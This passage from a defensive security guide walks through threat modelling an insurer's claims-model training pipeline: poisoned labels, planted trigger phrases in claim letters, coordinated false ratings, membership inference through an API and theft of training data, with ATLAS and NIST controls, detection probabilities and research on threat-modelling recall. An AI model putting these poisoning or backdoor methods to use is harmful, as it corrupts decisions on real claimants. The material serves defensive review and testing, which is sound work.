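days to copy them unnoticed. With one account that could read everything, 100,000 claims would take 500 days. With twenty such accounts they would take 25, and a thief with one specialist's login could copy all 2,000 injury claims in ten. The limit would not reveal someone who wanted a single person's medical history.

The preparation job is harder to monitor because it makes a bulk read every week. An intruder with its key would look like the job itself, and a limit of 200 would stop the job from working. Alerts for that account have to depend on other signs, such as a second full read in the same week, a read outside the scheduled hours or a connection from an unfamiliar machine. Temporary keys make misuse easier to detect, since each one should correspond to a single scheduled run.

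An alert also has to lead to action quickly. If nobody reads the alerts until the next morning, a thief who needs seven minutes will already have finished. The store could automatically suspend a handler's account at the limit, but after a big storm this might lock out honest handlers when claimants need them most. To avoid this, the team could let supervisors raise the limit for a day and record each change.

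The logs have to cover reads as well as changes, because a thief may copy data without changing it. The insurer should keep the logs where the accounts being logged cannot edit them, and for longer than a few months. Microsoft's storage link was public for almost three years, so a company that kept its logs for 90 days could not have found out who used such a link during most of that time.

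## From scenario to design control or accepted risk: a worked review

By the end of a walkthrough, the team knows where an attack would succeed and which existing controls would fail to stop it. The team then has to close the scenario by adding a named control, changing the design to remove the exposure, or having someone with the necessary authority accept the risk. An instruction such as "Keep an eye on the labels" does not close a scenario, because nobody could check later whether the team had followed it.

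The team should consider design changes before controls. Somebody has to maintain a control and keep it working every week, but a data flow that the team removes from the pipeline needs no further attention. For each exposed flow, the team should ask how much worse the model would be without it.

In *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing systems that use AI, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) write that an organisation left with residual risk can "accept, transfer, ignore, or manage" it by other means. A review team should not ignore a risk, and transferring one is often less helpful than it sounds. If the insurer bought cyber insurance, the policy might pay for lawyers and letters to claimants after a theft, but the thief would still have the medical details. The team should record an insured risk as accepted and cite the policy as part of the reason.

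A planned control gives no protection until it is built. US federal agencies track unfinished security work in a "plan of action and milestones", which draws on the findings and recommendations in the assessors' report. The insurer can keep a similar list, but it also has to decide whether to leave the flow closed until the control passes its test or have someone accept the risk until a set date.

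### Testing a control

For each proposed control, the team writes down which step of the scenario it stops, what evidence there is that it works, and what the attacker would do next.

Naming the step quickly rules out some popular ideas. For example, a second login check for the firm's labelling tool would help against stolen passwords, but it affects none of the seven steps of this attack because the dishonest worker uses his own login. The team should also note whether a control blocks the step, limits its effect or only reveals it. A control that reveals false labels is useful only if somebody reads the results and can stop the weekly run.

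Testing a control against the attack, or a harmless copy of it, gives good evidence of whether it works. A supplier's certificate or a successful run on clean data is weaker evidence. In July 2026, MITRE added a mitigation called "AI Red Team" (AML.M0035) that describes how to organise such tests. It advises testers to define success before they begin and to measure the effect on both the model and the wider system. In the labelling scenario, testers could measure the effect on the model by the share of burst-pipe claims that wrongly escape inspection, and the effect on the wider system by the money the insurer pays out on those claims. The entry also advises testers to remove modified data afterwards, which is especially important in a training-data pipeline because a false label left over from a test would be used in the next run.

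A review can easily overlook how an attacker will adapt to a control. MITRE's entry on cleaning up a model's inputs (AML.M0010) recommends testing against attackers who know about the cleaning and adapt to it. The entry concerns altered inputs to predictive models, but the advice applies equally to a check on labels. A worker who learns that the insurer rechecks labels could falsify fewer of them or choose claims on which honest people disagree.

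The team also has to know what happens when the control fails. If the label check crashes on Sunday night and the training job starts anyway, the insurer trains on unchecked labels that week and may not notice. The training job should verify that the check has completed before it starts. *SAFE-AI* lists this kind of protection as SC-24, "Fail in a Known State".

The insurer will probably have to write its own tests for poisoned data, because ready-made ones are scarce. MITRE (2026) describes playbooks and code for imitating attacks on AI systems, but the initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, which is of little use for testing a label check. One suggestion in AML.M0035 is to turn confirmed failures into regression tests, which a team repeats after every change. The insurer could keep one weekly file with known false labels and run it through a test copy of the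 pipeline whenever the preparation job changes.

### From an ATLAS technique to candidate controls

The team can look for controls in the mitigations section of ATLAS. For AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning, the relevant entries include "Sanitize Training Data" (AML.M0007), "Validate AI Model" (AML.M0008) and "Maintain AI Dataset Provenance" (AML.M0025). These are reasonable starting points, but none of the 37 mitigations in the July 2026 release mentions having a second person label the same record, which is the obvious control against a dishonest labeller.

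*SAFE-AI* offers a second route by connecting ATLAS techniques to controls in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: the environment, the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, they list an ATLAS technique number, the residual risk and the relevant controls for each element. They identify 100 controls in all.

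For data poisoning, they list five controls under AI data. The table applies each one to the dishonest labelling worker.

| NIST control | How the insurer might apply it | Why the false labels still get through |
|---|---|---|
| AC-14 Permitted Actions Without Identification or Authentication | Nobody can label a claim without logging in | The worker logs in |
| CM-07 Least Functionality | The firm switches off features its workers do not need | He needs only the ordinary labelling screen |
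| SC-08 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity | The firm encrypts and signs its weekly file | The labels are false before the firm signs the file |
| SI-04 System Monitoring | The insurer watches its servers for intruders | Nobody has broken into a server |
| SI-10 Information Input Validation | The preparation job checks that each category exists | A false label is a valid category |

The insurer could truthfully report all five controls as present and still lose money to the worker. Each control helps against some form of poisoning, but the list does not show whether a control affects any step of this attack. System monitoring could catch the worker if the insurer monitored each worker's labels as well as its servers, but a team would not know to do that from the control's name.

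The technique numbers can also lead to the wrong threat. Kressel and colleagues connect AML.T0024, which includes membership inference, only to attackers who want to copy the model. They connect AML.T0059 to the loss of data, for which the only control under AI data is protection of stored information. That control does not address dishonest ratings. AML.T0036, the technique for copying documents from D2, has no row in the threat table. The framework dates from April 2025, so its version of AML.T0020 does not include the feedback manipulation that MITRE added in July 2026.

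NIST groups controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much harm a failure could do. None of these baselines contains provenance (SR-04) or tainting (SI-20), which includes planting marked records so that a stolen copy can be recognised. Kressel and colleagues recommend both controls, but a company that uses only the baselines could miss them, so the insurer would have to add them deliberately.

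The residual-risk column may be the most useful part of *SAFE-AI* because it lists ways a control can fall short. For data poisoning, Kressel and colleagues warn that the "ground truth" used for checking may be incomplete or unrepresentative. The insurer has this problem because claims handlers often accept the model's suggestions, so their decisions after the launch may repeat the model's mistakes. Any settled claims the team uses for checking should therefore date from before the launch.

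*SAFE-AI* also contains interview questions and expected answers for assessors. These help a security engineer question the labelling firm, but a good answer is evidence only of what the firm intends to do, so the engineer also needs to test what it does. Kressel and colleagues call a control "hybrid" when the system's owner and an outside provider each carry out part of it. Tracing labels to workers is one example, because the firm has to record who chose each label and the insurer has to compare the results. The contract must therefore oblige the firm to keep those records.

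### How many false labels a second check would catch

The team chooses independent relabelling for the first scenario. Each week, the insurer's own claims handlers categorise a random 5% of the firm's 2,000 claims without seeing the firm's labels. A program then compares their labels with the firm's. Someone outside the firm should do the relabelling because the firm's two specialists handle all the burst-pipe claims and might be working together.

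If $k$ labels are false and the handlers notice every false label they check, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This is about 64% for 20 false labels and 99% for 100. The calculation treats each claim as having an independent 5% chance of a recheck, but drawing exactly 100 of the 2,000 claims gives nearly the same result.

Handlers will miss some false labels, because a dishonest worker can choose claims that honest experts also find difficult. If they notice a share $d$ of the false labels they check, the formula becomes

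$$1 - (1 - 0.05d)^k$$

| False labels | Handlers notice all ($d = 1$) | Handlers notice 60% | Handlers notice 20% | Labels correct, content malicious ($d = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% | 18% | 0% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 39% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 63% | 0% |

In the last column, $k$ counts malicious records rather than false labels. A policyholder might put a trigger phrase in a letter about a claim that the insurer should pay without an inspection. The firm's label would be correct and the handler would agree with it, so the comparison would find no error, even if the firm rechecked all 2,000 claims every week. This attack needs a control that examines or changes the text, such as replacing names with placeholders or testing the trained model with likely triggers.

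A wrong label is also not proof of an attack, because the handlers will find honest mistakes in about 3% of the labels they recheck. The insurer can tell an attack from honest mistakes if the firm's file shows who chose each label. Each of the ten workers labels about 200 claims a week, and the insurer rechecks about ten of them. If one worker falsifies 50 of his 200 labels every week and the handlers notice every false label they check, they will find about ten in four weeks. An honest worker would have about one mistake among his 40 rechecked labels, and his chance of having ten or more is below one in a million.

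The worker's best response is to falsify only the four claims a week that name the builder who bribes him. The chance of catching at least one then falls to 19% a week. Over twenty-five weeks the handlers would probably catch several, but would find it hard to recognise them as an attack. The insurer would recheck about 250 of his labels and find about twelve errors, of which roughly five would be falsified and seven would be honest mistakes. An honest worker would have seven or eight errors, and the difference is too small to justify an accusation.

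The insurer can improve its chances without checking more claims. If it spends fifty of its 100 weekly checks on the 100 burst-pipe claims, half of those claims get a second label, and the chance of catching at least one of four false labels in a week rises to

$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$$

Favouring burst-pipe claims leaves only fifty checks for the other 1,900 claims, so the chance of catching at least one of 20 false storm-damage labels falls from 64% to about 41%. The insurer should therefore keep the split secret from the firm and change it from time to time. It might still reasonably favour burst-pipe claims, because the walkthrough showed that two people control all of those labels.

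All these figures depend on $d$, which nobody knows in advance. To estimate it, the team can invent a false firm label for each of 20 settled claims, give the claims to the handlers, and count how many of their answers differ from the false labels. If 16 differ, the estimate is 80%, but the test is so small that the true figure could easily be 60% or 90%. The test should include borderline claims, because a careful attacker would choose those.

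### The insurer's five decisions

The next table completes the review. The scenario in which a broker uses the API to get the model to reproduce other people's details now also covers inference about a claimant. The theft scenario starts when an intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and finds the preparation job's key. All results and dates are invented, and the technique numbers come from ATLAS release 2026.07.

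| Scenario | Techniques | Control or design change | Test | Leftover risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered labels | AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 | Handlers relabel 100 claims a week; the firm's file identifies each worker; placeholders replace builders' names | Handlers check 20 claims with planted false labels and must notice at least 16 | False labels on borderline claims; malicious text with a correct label | **Control.** The claims director accepts the leftover risk for six months |
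| Changed content behind the public dataset's addresses | AML.T0008.002, AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020 | The insurer stops using the dataset and deletes F1 and D1 | An engineer confirms that no job can download pages and that D5 contains none | The public model at F2 may have learned from the same pages | **Design change.** The team adds the leftover risk to its record for F2 |
| Coordinated false ratings | AML.T0020; AML.T0059 if the aim is to ruin the data | Limits for each brokerage and category; training uses only the last eight weeks of ratings | Data scientist adds 48 false burst-pipe ratings to a test copy and compares it with a clean one | More than three brokerages working together | **Control.** Ratings stay out of training until it passes the test |
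| Inference about a claimant through the API | AML.T0024.000, AML.T0024.001, AML.T0057 | No confidence score; personal details removed before training; a program checks each reply | Membership test on 2,000 training claims and 2,000 held-out claims; planted policy numbers | A broker can sometimes guess whether a claim was in the training set | **Acceptance.** The claims director signs until 31 March 2027 |
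| Claims copied with a stolen pipeline credential | AML.T0012, AML.T0055, AML.T0035, AML.T0036, AML.T0025 | Separate keys that last three hours; no access to injury claims; no outside network; marked records | Security engineer uses the key at the wrong time, from another machine and on D5 | An intruder already inside during the weekly run can copy most of D2 | **Control.** The chief operating officer accepts the leftover risk for six months |

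The public dataset scenario scored lowest of the five and had the simplest answer, which was to delete the data flow. The data scientist fine-tuned one model with the web pages and one without them. On 2,000 held-out claims, the first chose the correct category 94.0% of the time and the second 93.9%, a difference well within chance, and handlers could not tell the two models' draft replies apart. If the pages had clearly improved the model, the team would have kept them and pinned a checked snapshot. Deleting the flow also removed work from the weekly run, which made the decision easy for the engineers to support.

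The rating control took longer to design. In a quiet week, users submit about 40 ratings on burst-pipe answers. The team limits each brokerage to two ratings a week in that category, so three dishonest brokerages can supply six, or 15%. That share is stable, but if the preparation job keeps old ratings, the number of false ones grows each week, reaching 102 after seventeen weeks. Using only the last eight weeks of ratings limits the total to 48, the number the data scientist plants in her test.

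She passes the control if the share of burst-pipe claims that wrongly skip inspection rises by no more than two percentage points on a test set of 1,000. The engineers have not yet built the brokerage limits, so she cannot run the full test before the launch. The API will collect ratings from the first day, but the preparation job will not read them. The insurer will go without a few months of feedback, which seems a small loss for a new model.

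The response to the theft scenario combines a control with a partial design change that stops the preparation job from reading the injury claims. For the remaining claims, the security engineer tries the key in three situations where it should fail. She also checks that each attempt produces an alert and that someone responds while the key is still valid.

To help detect theft, the team also adds fifty marked records to D2. These are invented claims, each with a phone number that the insurer controls and nobody else uses. A call to one of those numbers would be strong evidence that somebody had copied the claims. The preparation job must leave these records out of the training set so that the model does not learn from them. The records cannot prevent a theft, and they would not reveal one if the thief never contacted claimants.

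The API scenario also affects who may read the model registry, D6. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive too. By that reasoning, the insurer's fine-tuned models need protection similar to that of the claims in D5. An engineer who copied one to a shared test server could query it there without the API's reply checks or query limits.

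### What an acceptance record contains

An acceptance record needs an owner, a reason, evidence, an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision. Without them, a later reader cannot tell an informed decision from a forgotten problem. The insurer's record for the API scenario looks like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A broker who already has a claim may be able to tell whether it was in the training set |
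| Owner | The claims director |
| Reason | In a trial, differentially private training reduced accuracy from 94% to 91%, or about 60 more wrong categories a week; the tested attack did little better than guessing |
| Evidence | The attack correctly identified 30 of 2,000 training claims and wrongly flagged 20 of 2,000 held-out claims |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027; brokers lose access to the API unless the director renews the acceptance |
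| Reopening events | The insurer trains on injury claims or suspected frauds; the API returns confidence scores again; people other than staff and brokers get access; a later test identifies more than 3% of training claims at the same false-positive rate |

The owner should be someone who is accountable for the harm and has the budget to reduce it. An engineer who accepts a risk to finish a project on time usually has neither the accountability nor the budget. The privacy officer should advise on this record but not sign it, because she might later have to investigate the decision. *SAFE-AI* does not cover acceptance and refers readers to NIST's existing guidance. Under that guidance, a senior "authorizing official" makes the decision and may delegate the preparation but not the signature.

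The reason in the table compares the risk with the available control. The control would produce sixty more wrong categories a week, delaying or underpaying real claimants, whereas a broker would learn very little from the attack about a claim he already holds. Someone who disagrees can challenge the accuracy trial or the membership test. "The attack is unlikely" would be a poor reason, because it does not explain why the insurer prefers the risk to the control. Citing ATLAS's Feasible grade would be weaker still, since MITRE has not tested the insurer's model.

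The attack identified 1.5% of the training claims at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the record should mention that, because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 2%. The team therefore set the threshold for reopening the decision at 3%, so that ordinary variation would not repeatedly trigger a review.

The planted policy numbers need more caution. None of them appeared in 20,000 draft replies, which sounds reassuring. But if an event does not occur in $n$ independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about

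$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. For 20,000 replies that is one in 6,700. At that rate, seven or eight of the 50,000 replies a broker could collect in a year would contain a planted number. The check on outgoing replies should catch them, so the director can rely on more than the test. Without that check, the team would need a much larger test or a lower query limit before asking her to sign.

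If an expiry date triggers only an automatic reminder, a busy director may ignore it and the acceptance becomes permanent. Under the insurer's record, access ends by default on the expiry date, so the people who want the API to continue have a reason to arrange the next test. Reopening events cover changes that need review before that date. The engineer who adds a new data source may never have seen the acceptance record, so the form for requesting a source should include a question about whether it triggers one of these events.

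Small accepted risks can also add up. In the insurer's review, the claims director signs off on the risks from labels and API inference, while the chief operating officer signs off on the risk of theft. The same claimant could be harmed by more than one of these, and neither would see the total risk from her own records. One person, perhaps the head of risk, should review all the accepted risks together at least once a year.

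### Data poisoning in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data, poison pre-trained components or target confidentiality. The public model at F2 would count as a pre-trained component.

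The article requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. It does not prescribe a particular control or an acceptable share of false records, so a provider has to be able to explain its choices. The five-scenario table would help with that, but a company could fill it in carefully and still not meet the requirement. For example, the insurer's relabelling detects false labels but does not remove their influence from a model already in service. To respond to an attack and resolve it, the insurer also needs to know which records to delete and which models to replace.

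*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that the general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", but the labelling worker and the brokers have permission to use the systems they misuse. The later sentence on data poisoning does not repeat that limit, so a cautious provider would include insiders and contractors in its review.

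Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after they enter service to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The insurer's flow F15 creates this kind of feedback loop by returning the model's replies to the document store, although lawyers might disagree about whether a system "continues to learn" if its model is replaced each week with a fine-tuned version. Marking replies that began as model drafts and leaving them out of training would be a sensible precaution either way.

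According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, which are used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk systems embedded in regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were late. The wording of Article 15 described here predates the amendments, so a provider should check it against the consolidated text.

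The insurer's model is probably not high-risk, because it sorts property claims, and Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act might not even apply if the insurer has no connection with the EU. Both conclusions could change if another department reused the model to price health policies for customers in the EU, so the team should add new uses of the model to the events that reopen its decisions.

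## How well walkthroughs and ATLAS find real threats

The insurer's team closed all five of its scenarios, but it cannot tell from its own records how many serious threats it missed. Researchers can estimate how many a method misses by giving several teams the same system and comparing the threats they report with a reference list. They calculate precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of the reference list that a team found. Most of these experiments tested STRIDE or similar methods on ordinary software, so they are only indirect evidence about walkthroughs of data pipelines.

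### Student teams using STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) tested STRIDE on 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers, with about 50 pages of documentation. Each team drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the system, worked through a published catalogue of threats, and wrote up those it thought applied. Two security experts then marked the reports against the catalogue entries relevant to the system.

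| | Correct threats | False threats | Missed threats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the highest recall | 53 | 15 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Team with the lowest recall | 8 | 7 | 52 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Average of ten teams | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Most of what the teams reported was correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of the threats. Without one exceptional team, the average recall would have been only about 0.29. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, and the averages were slightly lower, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

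In the first two years, the average student team spent 25 person-hours on its analysis, about half of them writing up its findings. Teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching, but those that spent more time did not find more threats. A four-hour meeting of six people uses 24 person-hours, so each of the insurer's walkthroughs took about as many person-hours as one student analysis.

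The experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. If a team found a real threat that was not in the catalogue, the experts would have marked it incorrect, and overlooking such a threat did not lower a team's recall. The recall of 0.36 is therefore the share of catalogued threats that teams found, and the share of all real threats they found may have been lower.

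### STRIDE, Security Cards and Persona non Grata

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a larger comparison at the Software Engineering Institute, with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team used one method on either an aircraft-maintenance application or a drone, then learned another method and used it on the other system. The reference list consisted of the types of threat that professionals had identified.

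| Method | What prompts the reviewers | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of harm | 13 | Results varied greatly between teams |
| Security Cards | Cards about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about harm to people | 23 | Found the most types of threat, but also varied between teams |
| Persona non Grata | Detailed descriptions of imaginary attackers | 17 | Found a narrower range, but most consistently |

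Teams reported at most half of the valid threats, whichever of the three methods they used. With some methods, they also reported many types of threat that were not on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these may have been false or just unusual, so the study gives no firm rate of false threats.

Persona non Grata is the closest of the three to a threat walkthrough, because reviewers start with a particular attacker and his goal. If its results also apply to walkthroughs, two teams that applied the same scenarios to the insurer's design would probably find similar weaknesses, and both would miss whole types of threat.

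Counting threats is also a harsh way to judge a method meant to concentrate on a few serious ones. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study comparing a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until last. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and wrote detailed attack scenarios. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early, and the two groups were equally productive. This is the best evidence for working through a few scenarios in depth, though a case study cannot fully separate the technique's effect from the participants' abilities.

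### From software experiments to data pipelines

It is hard to say whether the students' recall in Scandariato and colleagues' study was higher or lower than a company team's would be. Students may do worse than professionals because they have less experience. But these students had several lectures on the method, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training, according to a report the study cites. The students also had ten days for the task and were graded on it.

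The difference between the systems probably matters more. The students could learn almost everything they needed from the documentation, but in the insurer's review the decisive fact about the two labelling specialists came from the contract manager. A laboratory test based on documents cannot measure how well a method brings out such facts. It also cannot show whether reviewers would correctly judge how many false labels it takes to change a model, which depends on the training method and the other data.

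A list of correct threats may still be very incomplete, and this is the main finding that carries over to data pipelines. Missing threats are no easier to notice in a data pipeline, and reviewers have less experience with data poisoning than with stolen passwords.

### Tests on systems that use AI

Studies of threat modelling for AI systems are newer and rarely measure precision and recall. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One of the methods, ThreatFinderAI, uses ATLAS as a source of threats. The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of ten kinds of risk written by security practitioners.

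The three methods identified different threats and gave limited help with software supply chains and security problems that involve people. This gap is a concern because the insurer's labelling scenario involves both a supplier and a dishonest person. But the company studied used ready-made models from Microsoft's cloud, so the study is a weak test of threats to training data. Covering one of ten broad categories is also much easier than finding a particular attack. For example, a method could raise data poisoning as a risk without leading anyone to ask how the labelling firm divides up its work.

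The researchers also surveyed seven of the company's developers about how useful the methods were and how much effort they would take. The developers had read a report of the results but had not done the analysis, so their answers are better evidence of whether a company would adopt the methods than of whether the methods find threats.

Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that trains its own models, which is closer to the insurer's case. They show how to draw such a system and list threats to it, but they did not run a controlled test. They also assume that any element that exchanges no data across a security boundary is safe, and leave it out. In the insurer's diagram, this rule would exclude the training store, D5, because F9 and F10 cross no boundary. The team would then miss an engineer who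 alters the training set directly.

### Threats written by language models

A language model can generate candidate threats much faster than a team can discuss them. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool that generates threat scenarios from a description of a system. Six of eight experts said that its scenarios reflected realistic threats to the systems under review. The experts also marked some threats as false, and they had judged most of these to be unrealistic as well. Such ratings help estimate precision but not recall, because an expert who reads only the generated list may not notice missing threats.

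In other tests, researchers gave language models known threats and asked for the matching STRIDE categories, which is easier than finding threats in a design. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), almost all the models classed eavesdropping on a mobile-network link as information disclosure. They left out spoofing and tampering, which the researchers treat as second-order threats, or attacks that the eavesdropping makes possible. A similar mistake in the insurer's review would be to record false labels in D3 but overlook the replies that carry the labels' influence back into D2.

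Newer models may do better, but size and specialised training have not solved the problem. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally chose the right categories more often, but the gains were, in the paper's words, "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity did not consistently beat general ones.

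The insurer could still use a language model to suggest more threats after the team has written its own list, but someone would have to check each suggestion against the diagram. If the team rejects forty-five of fifty suggestions, it has spent a lot of its meeting on false threats. The other five may be worth the effort, but the combined list could still be incomplete.

### How cases enter ATLAS

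The 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025 are a small sample of attacks on AI systems. Two empirical studies combined earlier sets of ATLAS cases with other sources to look for missing threats. The first was *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022). Tidjon and Khomh also worked on the second, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025). The AI Incident Database in the table is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

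| Source of cases | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| Research literature | 13 | 55 |
| Total stated in the study | 89 | 93 |

The 2022 figures add up to 88, one fewer than the stated total. More importantly, the main source changed from incident reports to research papers, which would probably change any ranking of the "most common" attacks even if attackers' behavior had stayed the same.

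Foundjem and colleagues report finding several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including theft of commercial language models through their APIs and leaks of memorised data. The July 2026 release of ATLAS includes techniques for both (AML.T0024 and AML.T0057). The study may have found new examples of techniques already in ATLAS, or ATLAS may have added the techniques since.

The extraction may also contain errors, because the researchers used ChatGPT-4o to collect attack methods and weaknesses from more than 300 articles. The study wrongly names GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on reports about cyberattacks and found that every model missed more than 20% of the attack campaigns and at least 10% of the vulnerability codes. Those error rates may not apply to research articles, but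 they are a reason to check a sample by hand before relying on such counts.

Even a perfectly accurate count of ATLAS cases would not show how often each attack happens. The instructions for contributors to the catalogue's first version asked for attacks on commercial systems in use, and for permission to share the details. An attack therefore enters the catalogue only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and is free to publish it. If $N$ attacks of one kind take place, victims notice a share $d$ of them, and a share $p$ of those reach the catalogue, the expected number of cases is

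$$E = N \times d \times p$$

Suppose dishonest labellers carry out 200 attacks, and victims notice 5% of them and publish 2% of those they notice. The expected number of cases is 0.2. Suppose also that 50 companies leave a storage account open, outsiders notice 60% of the accounts, and 20% of those reach the catalogue. The expected number of cases is then six. A reviewer who counted cases would conclude that open storage is the greater danger, although labelling attacks are four times as common in this example.

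Security researchers add another bias because they choose which attacks to demonstrate, and a new way to fool a chatbot suits a conference talk better than bribing a contractor does. ATLAS cases are good evidence that an attack can happen, and their details help reviewers write realistic steps. Like the maturity levels, though, they are a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

### ATLAS in a comparison of sixteen frameworks

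*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored ATLAS and fifteen other frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The threats fall into nine categories, and no framework covered a majority of the threats in any category. The framework with the highest overall score, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, reached 65.3%.

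These two seemingly conflicting results are compatible if 65.3% is the average score divided by the maximum of three, since the researchers scored each threat on a three-point scale. The average would then be 1.96, just below the researchers' expected minimum of 2. If the lowest possible score is one, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, so the percentage would not measure the share of threats covered.

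The reference list is also open to question. A language model produced about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the first review. The researchers told the model to exclude risks already documented for single AI models, which removed most of the threats that matter to the insurer's pipeline. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on ATLAS alone for a system of agents, but it barely tests how well ATLAS covers poisoned labels or stolen training sets.

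### Objection: a short list misses threats

Five scenarios cannot cover every threat to a pipeline, and the low recall in the experiments suggests that reviewers will not notice most of the gaps. This is a strong objection to a short list if the team would otherwise finish a full STRIDE analysis, but five scenarios are clearly better than no review. Tuma and colleagues' results also suggest that the threats a focused team finds are more likely to be serious.

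A team can estimate how much it is missing by having two people list threats separately before the meeting. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ real threats, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the security engineer lists 12 threats and the data scientist lists 10, 6 of which the engineer also found. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The true total is probably higher, because both people tend to notice the obvious threats and overlook the same obscure ones. A very small overlap would make the estimate unreliable, but it would also clearly show that five scenarios are too few.

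### Objection: a catalogue anchors reviewers on known attacks

A reviewer who starts with ATLAS may look only for attacks that resemble its entries. Similarly, David Jansson and Steven Smith showed in 1991 that engineering designers who had seen an example tended to copy its features, including its flaws. In the Software Engineering Institute's comparison, reviewers using the Security Cards, which were designed to move them away from checklists, found the most types of threat. Neither study tested ATLAS, so the size of the effect in a pipeline review is unknown.

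The usual reply is that people without a catalogue are also anchored, by whatever attack they last read about. In ATLAS, a security engineer can find attacks he may not know, such as membership inference. To get the benefits of both approaches, the insurer's team could spend the first half-hour writing scenarios from the diagram alone, and then open ATLAS. The team should also keep scenarios that have no technique number, because a missing number may only mean that nobody has published such an attack.

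### Shostack's criticism of Microsoft's guidance

Lists of review questions can narrow a review in the same way. Adam Shostack, whose four questions structure the insurer's review, criticised the machine-learning guidance by Marshall and colleagues in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed the guidance but thought its emphasis on review questions implied that a security adviser would arrive at the end of a project. He suggested asking about a team's plans instead, such as whether it will train on data from users, and added a question about how it will bring in each new data source.

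Shostack also wanted more diagrams. In a companion document, Microsoft describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it, and claims that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched such a system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back to the hospital's storage. He was also puzzled by the advice to change how reviewers view trust boundaries, because a complete diagram should already include the boundaries around training data.

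The insurer's review avoids most of these problems because it follows each attack through a diagram and takes place before anyone downloads data. But another of Shostack's criticisms still applies. He was surprised that the guidance said very little about bias, and that three of its eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. A walkthrough can also miss bias, because each scenario needs an attacker. If handlers used to inspect claims from poorer districts more often, the model could learn to do the same without anyone attacking it. The insurer needs a separate check for that kind of harm.

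### Objection: a walkthrough records confidence without testing controls

A completed table of scenarios and controls looks reassuring even if none of the controls work. The student experiment suggests that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how many threats they have found. Participants generally rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them.

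The insurer's rule that each control needs a test answers this objection only if people run the tests and record the failures. If a company skips the tests because the meeting went well, the main result of its walkthrough is a document.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that manual attack tests are slow and expensive and can miss some routes. Automated tests are faster, but the usual measure, the share of attempts that succeed, can vary between sessions. That share also depends on whether the attempts suit the application, so testers should imitate the attacks from the walkthrough.

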